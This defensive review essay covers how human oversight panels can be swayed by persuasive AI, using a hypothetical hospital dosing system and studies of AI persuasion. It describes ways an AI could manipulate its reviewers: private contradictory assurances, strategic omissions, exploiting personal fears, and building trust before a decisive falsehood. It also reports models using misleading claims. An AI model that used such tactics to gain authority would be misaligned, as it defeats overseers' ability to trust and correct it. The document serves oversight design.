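# Designing human review panels that resist persuasion by AI systems

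## What a review panel does and how persuasion can defeat it

A review panel is a group of people who must approve or reject a high-stakes decision by or about an AI system. Such panels rely on the old idea that several people are harder to fool than one. That idea is less reliable when the AI system supplies the analysis the panel uses to decide, because a system that can write a good safety analysis can probably also write a convincing bad one.

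Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to propose changes to patients' drug doses, and a doctor confirms each change before it takes effect. A panel of five must now decide whether the system may change doses, within set limits, without a doctor's approval. The panel consists of a kidney specialist, a clinical pharmacist, a senior nurse, a statistician and a patients' representative. None of them has time to read two years of dosing logs. They will discuss a safety analysis written by the system, which has read all the logs.

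Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, place this kind of step on a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. At A0 a system informs, and at A1 it advises. At A2 it prepares an order that a person must authorise case by case, at A3 it acts within bounds without that authorisation, and A4 is adaptive autonomous management. The hospital panel's five members are deciding on the move from A2 to A3, which Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary. For such moves they propose an "autonomy safety case", a document that links a system's authority to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks. They also insist that greater autonomy is optional. Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, distinguish changing a dose from lower-risk work such as monitoring and patient communication,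 and warn that strong benchmark results do not establish that autonomous prescribing is safe.

Utah has come fairly close to the position of this invented hospital. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles renewals of existing prescriptions. The system may not issue new prescriptions or alter treatment plans, and in the first of three phases a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. About three months in, the state office knew of no serious safety incident, but much of its evidence came from Doctronic, which had sent two monthly reports and its own analyses of cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed. The office also had a third party's report on attempts to break the system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for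 the medical licensing board, lists outside validation of the company's data among the improvements to the pilot. In October 2026, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the state let another company's system write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

In the hospital example, the *sender*, the party that supplies evidence and wants approval, is the AI system. In Utah it was the company. The *record* is the evidence and argument that all five members can see: the safety analysis, its tables, and the questions and answers at the hearing. If the statistician asks the system in a chat window to explain a table, and the other four never see the reply, the statistician and the system have a *private channel*. *Strategic persuasion* is communication that the sender chooses to bring about a particular decision, whether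 or not that decision is right.

The last clause matters because a sender with a safe product also wants approval and also picks its arguments. A panel that always refused could never be persuaded, but it would not help the hospital's patients, who may be waiting hours for dose changes that a machine could make in seconds. The aim is a panel that can be persuaded, but only by good evidence.

### Persuasion, manipulation and overreliance

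Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the sender deliberately causes a false belief. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a similar distinction, describing persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

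At the hospital, the system persuades with reasons if it reports the overdose rates before and after its introduction and the statistician can recompute both from the logs. It manipulates the nurse if it has learned that the nurse once lost a patient to a late dose change and mentions late dose changes whenever the nurse voices a doubt, even if everything it says is true. It deceives the panel if it writes that no patients were harmed when the logs show that two were.

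Omission is harder to classify. An analysis can report every number correctly but leave out the patients whose kidneys failed during treatment. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that even rational persuasion can lead to harm when people lack access to all the important information. Whether the omission is manipulation depends on why the patients were left out, which a panel of five can seldom tell from the finished document. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, finds that some authors use "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation, while others use it only for the rational kind. It expects people or AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion to mix the two. Strategic persuasion, as defined above, includes both.

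How the sender persuades a panel matters even when the panel reaches the right answer. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm because it subverts the target's own deliberation, and it also causes outcome harm if the target changes course and is worse off for it. A panel that approves a safe dosing system because the system flattered the panel's chair has suffered only process harm. But the panel has also shown that flattery works on it, and the next system to try flattery may not be safe.

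Words like "wants" and "deliberately" pose a further difficulty. Many definitions of deception rest on belief and intent, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* points out that these are awkward to apply to AI systems. The same review describes strategic deception as a selective kind that requires sensitivity to incentives. This idea is more useful to a panel because, without a theory of machine minds, the panel could check whether the system's account of the same dosing data changes when its own permissions depend on the answer. In one case, disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *Incident Report* of August 2026, a model under test tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused. Controlled experiments, several of which Simon reviews, have also found that conversations with AI systems shift people's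 views.

People can be misled by computer systems that were not built to persuade them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, gives clinical examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Where the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and wrong recommendations led to worse choices when they came with limited but easily understood explanations.

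EDPS suggests reducing overreliance by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and by training them with examples of the machine's failures. Both measures probably help against a persuasive sender too, but such a sender may adapt. For example, if the pharmacist tells the system why the first judgement was "no", the system can tailor its next answer to that reason.

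Overreliance can become *rubber-stamping*, which means approving without examining the evidence. EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme of automated welfare debts, in which many employees approved debt notices without proper review while their managers' targets rewarded volume. A sender doesn't need to persuade a panel that rubber-stamps. Rubber-stamping is also hard to detect from outside. Auditors found that Spanish police followed the ratings of VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, and Utah's slides report that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as with each other. Either figure could reflect a good system or deferential reviewers. Agreement is much stronger evidence of a good system when reviewers commit to their own judgments before seeing the system's.

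### Three ways a panel fails

Suppose that the dosing system is not safe enough and that the five members approve it anyway. The system may have persuaded each member separately, without the members influencing one another. The case for adding members is strongest in this situation. In the classical jury model, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the jurors err independently. The probability of a correct majority then approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004) call this result seemingly unrealistic in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*.

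In an invented example, the system has a 20% chance of persuading any one member to approve wrongly, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five approve wrongly is then about 6%, well below the 20% for a single member. If the system's chance with each member rises to 60%, the chance of a wrong majority becomes 68%, so the hospital would do better to let one member decide alone. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) says that groups beat individuals only "in suitable circumstances", and a system that can persuade most people most of the time removes one of those circumstances.

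An AI system can more easily persuade reviewers separately when it talks to each one in private. It can assure the pharmacist that doctors will keep control of the dangerous drugs, and assure the kidney specialist, who is tired of being woken at night, that doctors will hardly have to approve anything. Because each reviewer sees only their own chat, neither will notice the conflict that a reviewer who saw both answers might catch.

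The sender may also need to persuade only one member. If the pharmacist is the only one who understands dosing software, and opens the meeting by calling the analysis excellent, the other four may defer. This is usually called *herding*, where people follow earlier votes or opinions instead of their own judgement. Four of the five approvals then add almost no information. Adding a sixth member would not help much, and could even hurt if the new member were another respected person the sender could persuade.

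How much a second reviewer adds depends on what that person knows about the first reviewer's judgement. EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks a critical decision. In the sequential version, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision, which leaves time for reflection. In the parallel version, two people judge at the same time without knowing each other's answers, so neither can influence the other. The hospital could apply the parallel version by collecting five sealed opinions before the panel meets. The members still need to talk, though, because discussion can spread one member's discovery as well as one member's mistake. If only the nurse has noticed that the system doubles doses after a change of shift, the others need to hear that from the nurse.

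A panel can also fail because the record is misleading. In the earlier example, the analysis leaves out the patients with kidney failure. All five members could read it carefully, talk to no one, seal their opinions and reason without mistakes, and all five would still be wrong. This is a *correlated error*, in which several members make the same mistake because of a shared cause. (Deference to the pharmacist also produces one, in a different way.) Dietrich and List point out that the classical model treats each vote as independent evidence of the truth, whereas in courtrooms and many expert panels the votes depend on one shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads everyone who reads it well, and adding members can't make the panel more reliable than the evidence.

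A fifth reader can still help. The patients' representative may ask what became of the people who dropped out of the tables, a question that might never occur to the statistician. Different training helps readers catch flaws that are visible in the document, such as totals that do not add up or a drug that appears in one table and not in the next. But no number of readers can detect an omission that the document gives no sign of. To find one, someone has to get evidence that did not pass through the sender, for instance by sampling patients from the hospital's own logs and recalculating the harm rate.

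That is a different job from voting, and it leads to the *separation of roles*, which means giving the tasks of presenting, challenging, checking and deciding to different people. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* shows why with a case from a cancer ward, where an AI system drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient whose kidneys are getting worse. The draft is plausible but may miss local protocols, recent dose changes or the trend in the laboratory values. The ward has to settle who may decide, who verifies and who signs, as well as whether the dose is correct. On the hospital's five-member panel, the AI system has done the presenting and, since nobody else has read the logs, most of the checking, so the members have to rely on the system's own work when they decide.

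These failures can occur together. The pharmacist can believe a misleading record and then persuade the nurse, while the system eases the statistician's doubts in private. Fixing one failure may not fix the others. Sealed opinions, for example, stop herding but don't make the record any less misleading.

### The choices open to a hospital

Someone at the hospital first has to decide who sits on the panel, which affects what the panel can notice and what its members stand to gain. Utah's partial list of its healthcare AI advisory group has twelve names, mostly clinicians and researchers, along with a state legislator, a partner in a venture firm and the chief executive of a health company. The hospital also has to settle who appoints the five members, which could be its board, the patients or the company that sells the dosing system. Rotation, which means replacing or reassigning reviewers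 on a schedule or at random, gives a sender less time to learn what works on them, but it also gives reviewers less time to learn the sender's habits.

The voting rule sets how many approvals the system needs, such as three of the five or all five. Channel rules determine whether members may question the system alone and whether its answers go into the record. Layers are successive checks by different bodies. For example, a decision approved by a hospital panel might still need a regulator's approval. Each layer needs the power to stop a decision. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied, according to EDPS.

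Several of these ideas appear in a 2023 proposal by Laux, which EDPS summarises under the name "institutionalised distrust". Laux would build oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken, and recommends measures including limited terms or rotation, collective decisions and narrow mandates. On this account, collective decisions reduce individual biases but do not guarantee greater competence. Limited time constrains all of these measures. In its slides, Utah asks the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, and a panel with that many files will be tempted to accept the sender's summary without checking it.

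Few experiments have tested a human panel against a persuasive AI system. Much of what we know about designing such panels therefore comes from older settings in which people judged evidence from others who had something to gain, such as juries, drug advisory committees and pollution audits.

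## AI systems against expert human persuaders

Most experiments on AI persuasion put one person in a chat with one persuader. This setup resembles the hospital's statistician questioning the dosing system alone, through a private channel, so the results give some idea of how far that conversation might move the statistician's opinion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in which persuaders tried to change the views of 6,923 people, and preregistered all four designs before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell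 participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and a persuader's effect is how much more participants' ratings moved than the control group's.

The AI side consisted of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by supplying information. The first human group was 132 ordinary online workers, who could earn a £10 bonus. The next groups were 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and also earned a bonus for each conversation, which increased with their persuasive effect relative to the AI's.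 The final group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who were paid £140 an hour and had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

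The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, and many participants crossed the middle of the scale, which matters because a panel member has to vote yes or no. Among those who started out against a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only a little, from 7.0 points with less informed participants to 5.4 with better informed ones, though even a well-informed survey participant has far less expertise than a kidney specialist.

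The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The sums are tiny, but participants gave up real money, which a rating on a scale does not require.

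### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be chance. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

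Restricting the AI worked much better. In the first experiment, it had answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Holding it to roughly the debaters' length and speed eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The likely reason is the number of factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 under the restriction. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that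 their partner had lied or made things up.

This is the best evidence so far for limiting how much a sender can show a panel, and how fast. A limit also makes checking feasible. If the hospital's statistician needs ten minutes to check one claim against the logs, 37 claims take more than six hours, while 12 take two hours.

The experiment reduced message length and speed together, so it doesn't show which matters more. The slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, who moved people by nearly ten points. The result supports having a limit but doesn't establish what the limit should be, and a safety analysis does not fit into 50-word messages. A sender with room for only 12 claims will also choose them carefully, and is unlikely to include the patients with kidney failure. I would expect a limit on what the system volunteers, combined with a right for members to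 demand more on any point, to lose less information than a flat cap, but the experiment did not test this. A panel could also replace the conversation with a document. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 British participants and 19 language models, in which conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single static message. But a hospital that allowed only written submissions would give up some of its members' ability to probe, and some evidence, described below, suggests that probing helps people tell true claims from false ones.

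### Questions with a right answer

Unlike political opinions, the question of whether a dosing system harms more patients than doctors do has a right answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion with quiz questions, which come closer to a reviewer's task. They had 888 people answer ten two-choice questions for money. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

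People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders had weaker effects in both directions (78.0% and 62.4%). A second model, DeepSeek v3, also lowered accuracy when it argued for wrong answers, from 75.3% to 57.8% on a somewhat different set of questions.

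Claude raised scores by 12.2 points when it was truthful and lowered them by 15.1 when it was not, so on this quiz a person would have gained from listening only if Claude was truthful more than about 55% of the time. A hospital would hope its system is truthful far more often than that, but the system may be truthful less often than its general record suggests when the question decides its own permissions.

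Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether an advisor's track record affects how often people adopt its answers. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first four discussions, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

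In the first experiment, 123 students discussed questions with an AI advisor, GPT-4.5, and learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the advisor persuaded them 95% of the time if its first four answers had all been right, 80% if its record was mixed, and 61% if all four had been wrong. In the second experiment, another 128 students received no such feedback, and the advisor's record made little difference to how often it persuaded them (90%, 88% and 89%).

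In the third experiment, with 420 students, the advisor had the harder task of talking participants out of a correct answer in which their average confidence was 95%. With feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time when its previous advice had all been right and 21% of the time when it had all been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A panel that approves a system and never learns how its patients fared is like the students who got no feedback. But feedback can also make a deceptive system more credible. The advisor that won 67% of the time had told the truth four times before arguing for a falsehood, and its good record made the falsehood much more persuasive. A dosing system that reports honestly on a hundred routine matters could gain the same advantage for the one report that decides how much authority it gets. If so, outcome data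 protects a panel well against a system that is usually wrong, but poorly against one that is wrong only in its most important reports.

Jones and colleagues also compared full conversations with a one-line hint that only named an answer. Conversations persuaded people 42% of the time and hints 17%. In the earlier discussions without feedback, the conversational advisor won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, while hints showed no such gap. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that talking to an advisor makes people easier to persuade and also gives them a chance to notice a bad argument. That chance is greatest for people who already have a view. Pooling their experiments, the researchers estimated that being right made an AI advisor about one percentage point more persuasive with people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points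 more persuasive with people who were 90% confident. That fits the European Data Protection Supervisor's advice that reviewers record their own judgement first, although writing down a guess may not make a reviewer any more confident in it.

Both teams barred participants from looking anything up. The hospital's panel members can open the logs, so the quiz results probably overstate the danger to a panel that does its own checking, though they may be about right for a panel that does not.

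### Arguing back

AI may persuade people more easily because they argue with it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were chatting with either an AI or another person, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it held no real opinion or a fixed one, so they saw little point in arguing.

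The evidence is mixed on whether people resist arguments more when they know an AI is involved. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved in a debate became more critical of its arguments. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of those advised by GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, yet it still outperformed human advisors by 83% to 65% across all discussions. Tomaino's design isolates the effect of people's beliefs about the source by holding the actual source of the replies constant. But its topic was whether to exercise in the morning, and a reviewer who has to defend a decision to a hospital board may feel more obliged to object.

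Objecting to an AI system's answers may not be enough to resist its persuasion. Randazzo and colleagues observed 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, and found that when consultants challenged the model, such as by questioning a figure, it responded with more persuasion instead of the check they wanted. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models might behave differently.

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the position it had to defend, almost always when that position was false, and more often when the participant had disagreed from the start. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. When arguing for false answers, it also used misleading statements in more conversations than GPT-4.5 did (84% against 66%). Both models had instructions to persuade, so these figures show how firmly GPT-5 can hold a false position, but not how it would respond to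 an ordinary reviewer's doubts. If the system keeps its position under questioning, the hospital shouldn't treat that as a sign that it is right. The pharmacist who doubts a harm rate learns more by recalculating it than by asking the system whether it is sure.

Participants were also poor at judging motives. Those who had been advised by an advisor that was always wrong, and had seen the correct answers, rated it as often incorrect. But they thought it was about equally likely to be making honest mistakes or deliberately misleading them. A panel that discovers a false figure will face the same uncertainty, and may be too quick to accept an apology and a corrected table.

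### Personal data and repeated contact

An AI system with personal data about its reviewers might tailor its arguments to each one, which looked like a serious advantage in 2024. The OECD's *AI Language Models Proven More Persuasive Than Humans in Online Debates* (2024) summarises a Swiss study in which language models were more persuasive than people in online debates, especially when they had personal data about their opponents.

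Later and larger evidence is less alarming. In the study of 42,000 people that Simon describes, tailoring answers to participants' attitudes and demographics added little persuasion, while including more facts added a good deal. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) found a similar result for psychological tactics. Its 233 participants discussed hypothetical purchases or emotional problems with one of three assistants. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a set of established manipulation techniques. In the emotional scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the hidden aim alone, and 41.5% with the techniques added. Most people in every group still called their assistant helpful.

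Flattery may be an exception. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, AI advisors that flattered the participant in their first message succeeded more often, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it might partly have been a response to participants who were already friendly.

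For the hospital, this suggests that limiting how many claims the system can make is more urgent than keeping the members' ages and politics from it. The evidence doesn't cover what a system might learn by serving the same panel for years, such as which objections the statistician drops when the meeting runs late. That knowledge is much more relevant to its task than a demographic profile.

Repeated contact on its own has not made AI more persuasive in these experiments. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost roughly one point of compliance with each further question. This decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When participants had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they later followed it in 60.5% of cases instead of 72.6%. Their compliance with human persuaders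 did not fall in the same way. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which gave participants no feedback, persuasion did not change systematically over the five discussions.

People seem to start with considerable trust in an AI and lose it when they catch a mistake. A panel that rotates its members often would keep losing its knowledge of the AI's mistakes unless departing members recorded them for their successors. Five discussions or ten quiz questions in one sitting are weak evidence about years of contact, during which people might develop a friendship with an AI or a dependence on it that the experiments could not capture.

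In the same experiments, people who scored higher on "need for cognition", a disposition to enjoy effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. The difference was about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale, which is too small for the scale to be much use in selecting panel members.

### The laboratory and the field

If these models persuade as well in practice as they do in studies, the results should be visible, because every campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that no such results are visible and concludes that success in studies does not translate into real-world persuasion.

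In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a more tentative version of the same view. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships, and guesses that current AI is more persuasive than the median person but less so than the median professional. The experiments suggest that AI is more persuasive than this, but Linch considers their set-ups contrived and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects. Linch also objects that the donation study involved fractions of a pound, so it may reveal little about real giving.

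Simon explains the gap by arguing that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Simon cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach voters, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful saving but not a revolutionary one. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that 14 minutes of sustained conversation is hard to reproduce without paying people.

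The hospital pays the nurse and the statistician to read the dosing system's analysis, so they can't scroll past it. If AI systems persuade fewer people outside the laboratory because people don't give them enough attention, a review panel is one setting where the laboratory results should still hold.

One covert and widely condemned field experiment supports this. Linch recounts how researchers in Zurich ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile of users. In an earlier OpenAI test, raters had placed the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two percentiles measure different things, and the accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim. Still, the model did better in the field than its laboratory score suggested,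 at least with an audience that had asked for counterarguments.

Persuasion also doesn't need to last as long to sway a panel as it does to sway an election, because a panel may vote on the afternoon of the hearing, when the effect is near its height. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their first three experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Leaving some days between hearing and vote might therefore help, but the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation and again months later, so their data can't show how many days would be enough.

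Survey participants and reviewers differ in more than attention. Voters hear from the other side, but the participants in these chats did not. A hospital panel resembles the laboratory in this respect if only the dosing system has read the logs, and is more like an election if someone else has read them and argues against approval. Reviewers also know that the sender is seeking approval, and they may have to answer for a bad decision. These differences probably make them harder to persuade than someone earning £12 an hour for a survey. How much harder is unknown, because the experiments on expert persuaders used experts only as persuaders.

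## AI systems taking part in group discussions

After the hospital's statistician has questioned the dosing system, the five members have to discuss what they think. An AI system can take part in that discussion, most plausibly as a facilitator that summarises what people say and keeps the meeting moving. This role seems harmless because a facilitator does not have to argue for anything.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested LLM facilitators at Google DeepMind. Their 879 participants, in groups of three, helped decide how to split $7,200 between nine charities. In each of three rounds, a group considered three of the charities. Each member privately divided a budget among them, discussed the split with the group by text for five minutes, and then divided the budget again. The researchers measured consensus on a scale from 0 to 100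 by rescaling Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between people's answers with the disagreement expected by chance. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the real donations.

The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that followed a list of principles and stepped in when, for example, members agreed without giving reasons.

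Gemini did not raise consensus significantly in either facilitator role, perhaps because groups already agreed closely and had little room to improve. Both facilitators were supposed to be neutral, but they changed what some groups agreed on. Compared with rounds without AI, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators often repeated budget splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, and that this gave unusual numbers more weight than they deserved.

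This steering result was exploratory because the team designed the study to measure consensus, not shifts for single charities. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons in which a shift could have appeared by chance. The shift for the Global Fund for Women is large enough to survive a correction for this, but someone should repeat the experiment before a hospital relies on the figure.

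The finding also shows that consensus is an imperfect sign of a good decision. Three people who each give a charity 40% agree as much as three who each give it 34%. If an AI facilitator nudged all five members of the hospital's panel towards approval, their unanimous vote would look the same as one based on the evidence.

Asking the members whether the facilitator was fair would not help much either. Participants in the charity study preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But turns were about as unevenly distributed with AI as without it, and people took slightly fewer (14 per round instead of 15). The summarising facilitator wrote 186 words per round, more than the three people combined. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the steering occurred.

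### Several AI agents in one group

If each of the five members of the hospital's panel brought an AI assistant into the meeting, the discussion would include as many AI systems as people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the proportion of AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, software paired players at random and showed both the same tangram, a figure made of simple geometric pieces. Each player wrote one sentence describing the figure, then saw the other's sentence. The more similar the two sentences were, the more both players earned. There was no correct description, so the game measured only whose way of describing the figure spread.

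With three agents among the 24 players, the final descriptions were 8% more similar than in an all-human group. The agents seemed to adapt to the humans more than the humans adapted to them, though with so few agents this could be chance. When agents made up a third or more of the group, the humans adapted more to the agents. Agreement was 23% lower than in the all-human group when a third of the players were agents, and 15% lower when half were. It recovered in the group with 18 agents and six humans, but this group had adopted the agents' style. Players settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit" where humans dominated, and on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical" where agents did.

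The agents had this influence partly because they all ran on the same model. They described the figure in similar ways from the first round and changed their descriptions less than the humans did. Agents running on a weaker model were less consistent from round to round and had less influence when they made up the same share of the group.

Five assistants built on one model could give all five members of the hospital's panel the same view of the dosing data, and the members might mistake this for five independent opinions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a related effect among human teams that answered questions with AI helpers. When a team started with the right answer, the AIs misled it in only 1.7% of cases overall, but in more than 10% of cases where the AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

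Chen and colleagues also examined how people responded when they thought a message came from an AI. Players knew that any partner might be an AI, but not which ones were. After the game, they reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been human, and rated their willingness to adopt the partner's description on a five-point scale. They were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, even after the researchers allowed for how similar the descriptions were. Some may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the description. In the group with 18 agents, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed, although the human members agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three agents. The researchers attribute this to conformity, with people adopting what had become normal in the group without being convinced by it.

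Reluctance to be persuaded by an AI can protect people only if they recognise the AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), AI teammates with supportive or contrarian personas joined ten-minute discussions in groups of three, and the humans often did not detect them. Labelling every AI message would be an easy precaution for the hospital.

The proportions are much less certain. Chen and colleagues recruited only enough people for one group at each proportion, so the dip at a third and the recovery at three quarters may partly reflect who was in those groups. Describing a tangram is also very different from judging a safety analysis, where members can appeal to facts. The experiment is a reason to limit the number of AI agents and to avoid using the same model for all of them, but it doesn't show that a panel is safe if fewer than a third of its participants are AI.

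### Facts that only one member knows

AI facilitators can also help a group find the right answer. Suppose only the nurse knows about the doubled doses after a change of shift, and only the pharmacist has heard of another hospital that switched the system off. Each fact looks minor by itself, and everything all five members have read favours approval. This is a *hidden profile*, a group task in which members can find the right answer only by sharing facts that each holds alone. Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

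*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden profile task in which groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. If a good fact counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, the fictional city of Eldoron scored 6 on all the facts, and its rival Myloria scored 2. But each member received only some of the facts, and in every member's share Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. A group that voted without talking would therefore have chosen Myloria unanimously.

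A hiring task produced the more encouraging result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a faculty job. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, four shared with the whole group and two that only that member had. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member, or raise an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It wrote to everyone in half of those groups and to each member privately in the other half.

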